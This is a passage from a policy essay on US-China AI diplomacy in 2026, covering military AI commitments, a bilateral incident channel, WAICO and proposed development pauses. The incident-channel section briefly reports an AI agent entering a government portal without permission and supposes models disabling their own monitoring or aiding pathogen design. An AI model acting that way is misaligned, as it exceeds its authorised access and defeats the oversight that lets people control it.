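At that meeting Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. But he rejected global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*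 (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) noted that the disputes over chips and export controls were unchanged.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the nuclear commitment of 2024, but it is less certain, because the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control only in general terms and contains no military agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

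A human could be "involved" in every strike and still have little control over the attack, for example if an AI system proposed two hundred targets in an hour and an officer approved each one after ten seconds. In February 2026, 35 governments at a conference in Spain endorsed a more detailed set of principles for military AI, but the United States and China did not.

### An alert line without a threshold

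The incident channel is the agreement that bears most directly on frontier risk, but it is still mostly an intention. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing, because the agent's behaviour could be seen as a warning for everyone who runs such systems or as a matter for only OpenAI and Australia. Without a threshold for alerts, each government will decide for itself what to report, and will probably stay silent.

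China and the United States both have good reasons to keep quiet about AI incidents. If China reported that one of its models had helped someone design a pathogen, it would give Washington an argument for stricter chip controls. An American alert about a model that had disabled its own monitoring might reveal to Chinese engineers what that model could do. A channel for sharing such reports is therefore useful only if each side expects the other to use it honestly, and that trust comes from practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this case for talking regularly before an emergency. Officials could start with monthly test messages and incidents that are already public, neither of which would reveal anything sensitive.

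By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) cites analysts who said the new chip curbs could test the limits of the détente.

### What WAICO could add

None of WAICO's three stated priorities concerns severe risk. The organization has no stated duty to test models or receive incident reports, though its Council could create a working group to do either.

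A testing group would be the more practical of the two. With a few dozen engineers and rented chips, it could test open-weight models before members' ministries used them, and publish the results. Most of those models are Chinese, so the results would be credible only if China let the group publish unfavorable ones.

Sharing reports of serious incidents would be harder. If a model found a way into power-grid software, the report would have to go to 38 member governments, and some of them, including Russia and Iran, might use it for an attack before engineers had fixed the flaw. The United States, where new dangers usually appear first, is not a member and would be unlikely to send such a report to Shanghai. For serious incidents, a confidential channel between the United States and China would work better than a large organization, provided that someone then warned other countries.

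### Would a development-first order neglect the danger?

The strongest doubts about China come from critics, such as China Media Project, who think it has priorities other than frontier risk. Bessent is harsher, arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. Both imply that a China-led order would focus on training, infrastructure and trade while the gravest risks grew.

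China's conduct in large meetings supports this. The APEC leaders' statement on emerging technology that China steered through in Shenzhen concerned jobs, public services and digital infrastructure, according to Xinhua's report of a briefing by Wang Yi. WAICO's priorities have the same emphasis. A plausible explanation is that a host that wants signatures will give governments what they ask for, and most governments in these bodies have no frontier laboratory. They gain little visible benefit from rules on frontier models, and they would notice at once if those rules delayed the arrival of free models.

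Yet the doubters have difficulty explaining Xi's own statements. He raised human control in Shanghai in July, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, two of those times to the leader whose cooperation matters most. Development and safety can also go together. An official in Zambia who learns to test a model for bias can also learn to test whether it helps with malware, and Zambia would suffer as much as anyone from an engineered disease. The criticism is right about the institutions China has built so far, but it is weaker as a prediction. It is weaker still as an argument for American leadership, since the G20 text that the United States secured contained just as little about severe risk.

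### Could China be a serious partner?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is encouraged by official Chinese warnings about catastrophe, and Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States promising. The argument for optimism starts with the Chinese leadership's dislike of any power it does not control, which would include an AI system that ignored instructions. The leadership can already delay a chatbot's launch until it passes a test, and few Chinese companies would defy an order to stop training. If convinced of the danger, it could act within days, while an American president might face lawsuits and opposition from Congress.

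The record so far shows that China has the capacity to stop an AI laboratory's work, but not that it has used it. China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, rejected a coordinated slowdown and has set no binding threshold for its own laboratories. Because the state can act quietly, foreigners would struggle to tell whether it had stopped a laboratory or let it continue. American companies' leaks, publications and public disputes give outsiders some evidence to check.

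China would be a more convincing partner if it let foreign testers examine an unreleased model, even if only once and under guard. Giving an early warning about a Chinese model would help almost as much. Neither step would require China to trust the United States much.

### Only a bargain?

Amodei argues that regulating frontier development would require the United States and China to cooperate. Brookings also argues for cooperation between them on urgent risks, and says their talks would have to address wider international cooperation. On this view, neither country can lead alone because either could make the other's restraint ineffective.

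If Chinese laboratories are about six months behind American ones, a three-month American pause would halve the American lead. After six months, Chinese models would have reached the point where American ones stopped, and after nine they would probably be ahead. No American president is likely to accept that without a matching promise from Beijing. A Chinese pause would hardly change when dangerous abilities first appear, because American laboratories would go on developing them.

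The United States and China need a bargain because they are rivals, but their rivalry also makes one hard to reach. Amodei also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, so to Beijing the proposal looks like a request to accept second place. Tighter chip controls would let America pause for longer without falling behind, but would make China less willing to agree to a pause. Each side would also want to inspect the other's data centres, and neither has offered access.

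Changing the pace of development would take a bargain, but China could act alone to reduce the risk of dangerous abilities spreading, by attaching a safety test to its planned export licence. Anyone can copy a published Chinese model, including any dangerous abilities it has, whereas a closed American model stays on the company's servers. Publishers of open models elsewhere could still release them without such a test, but few of those publishers are as close to the frontier as Moonshot and Z.ai.
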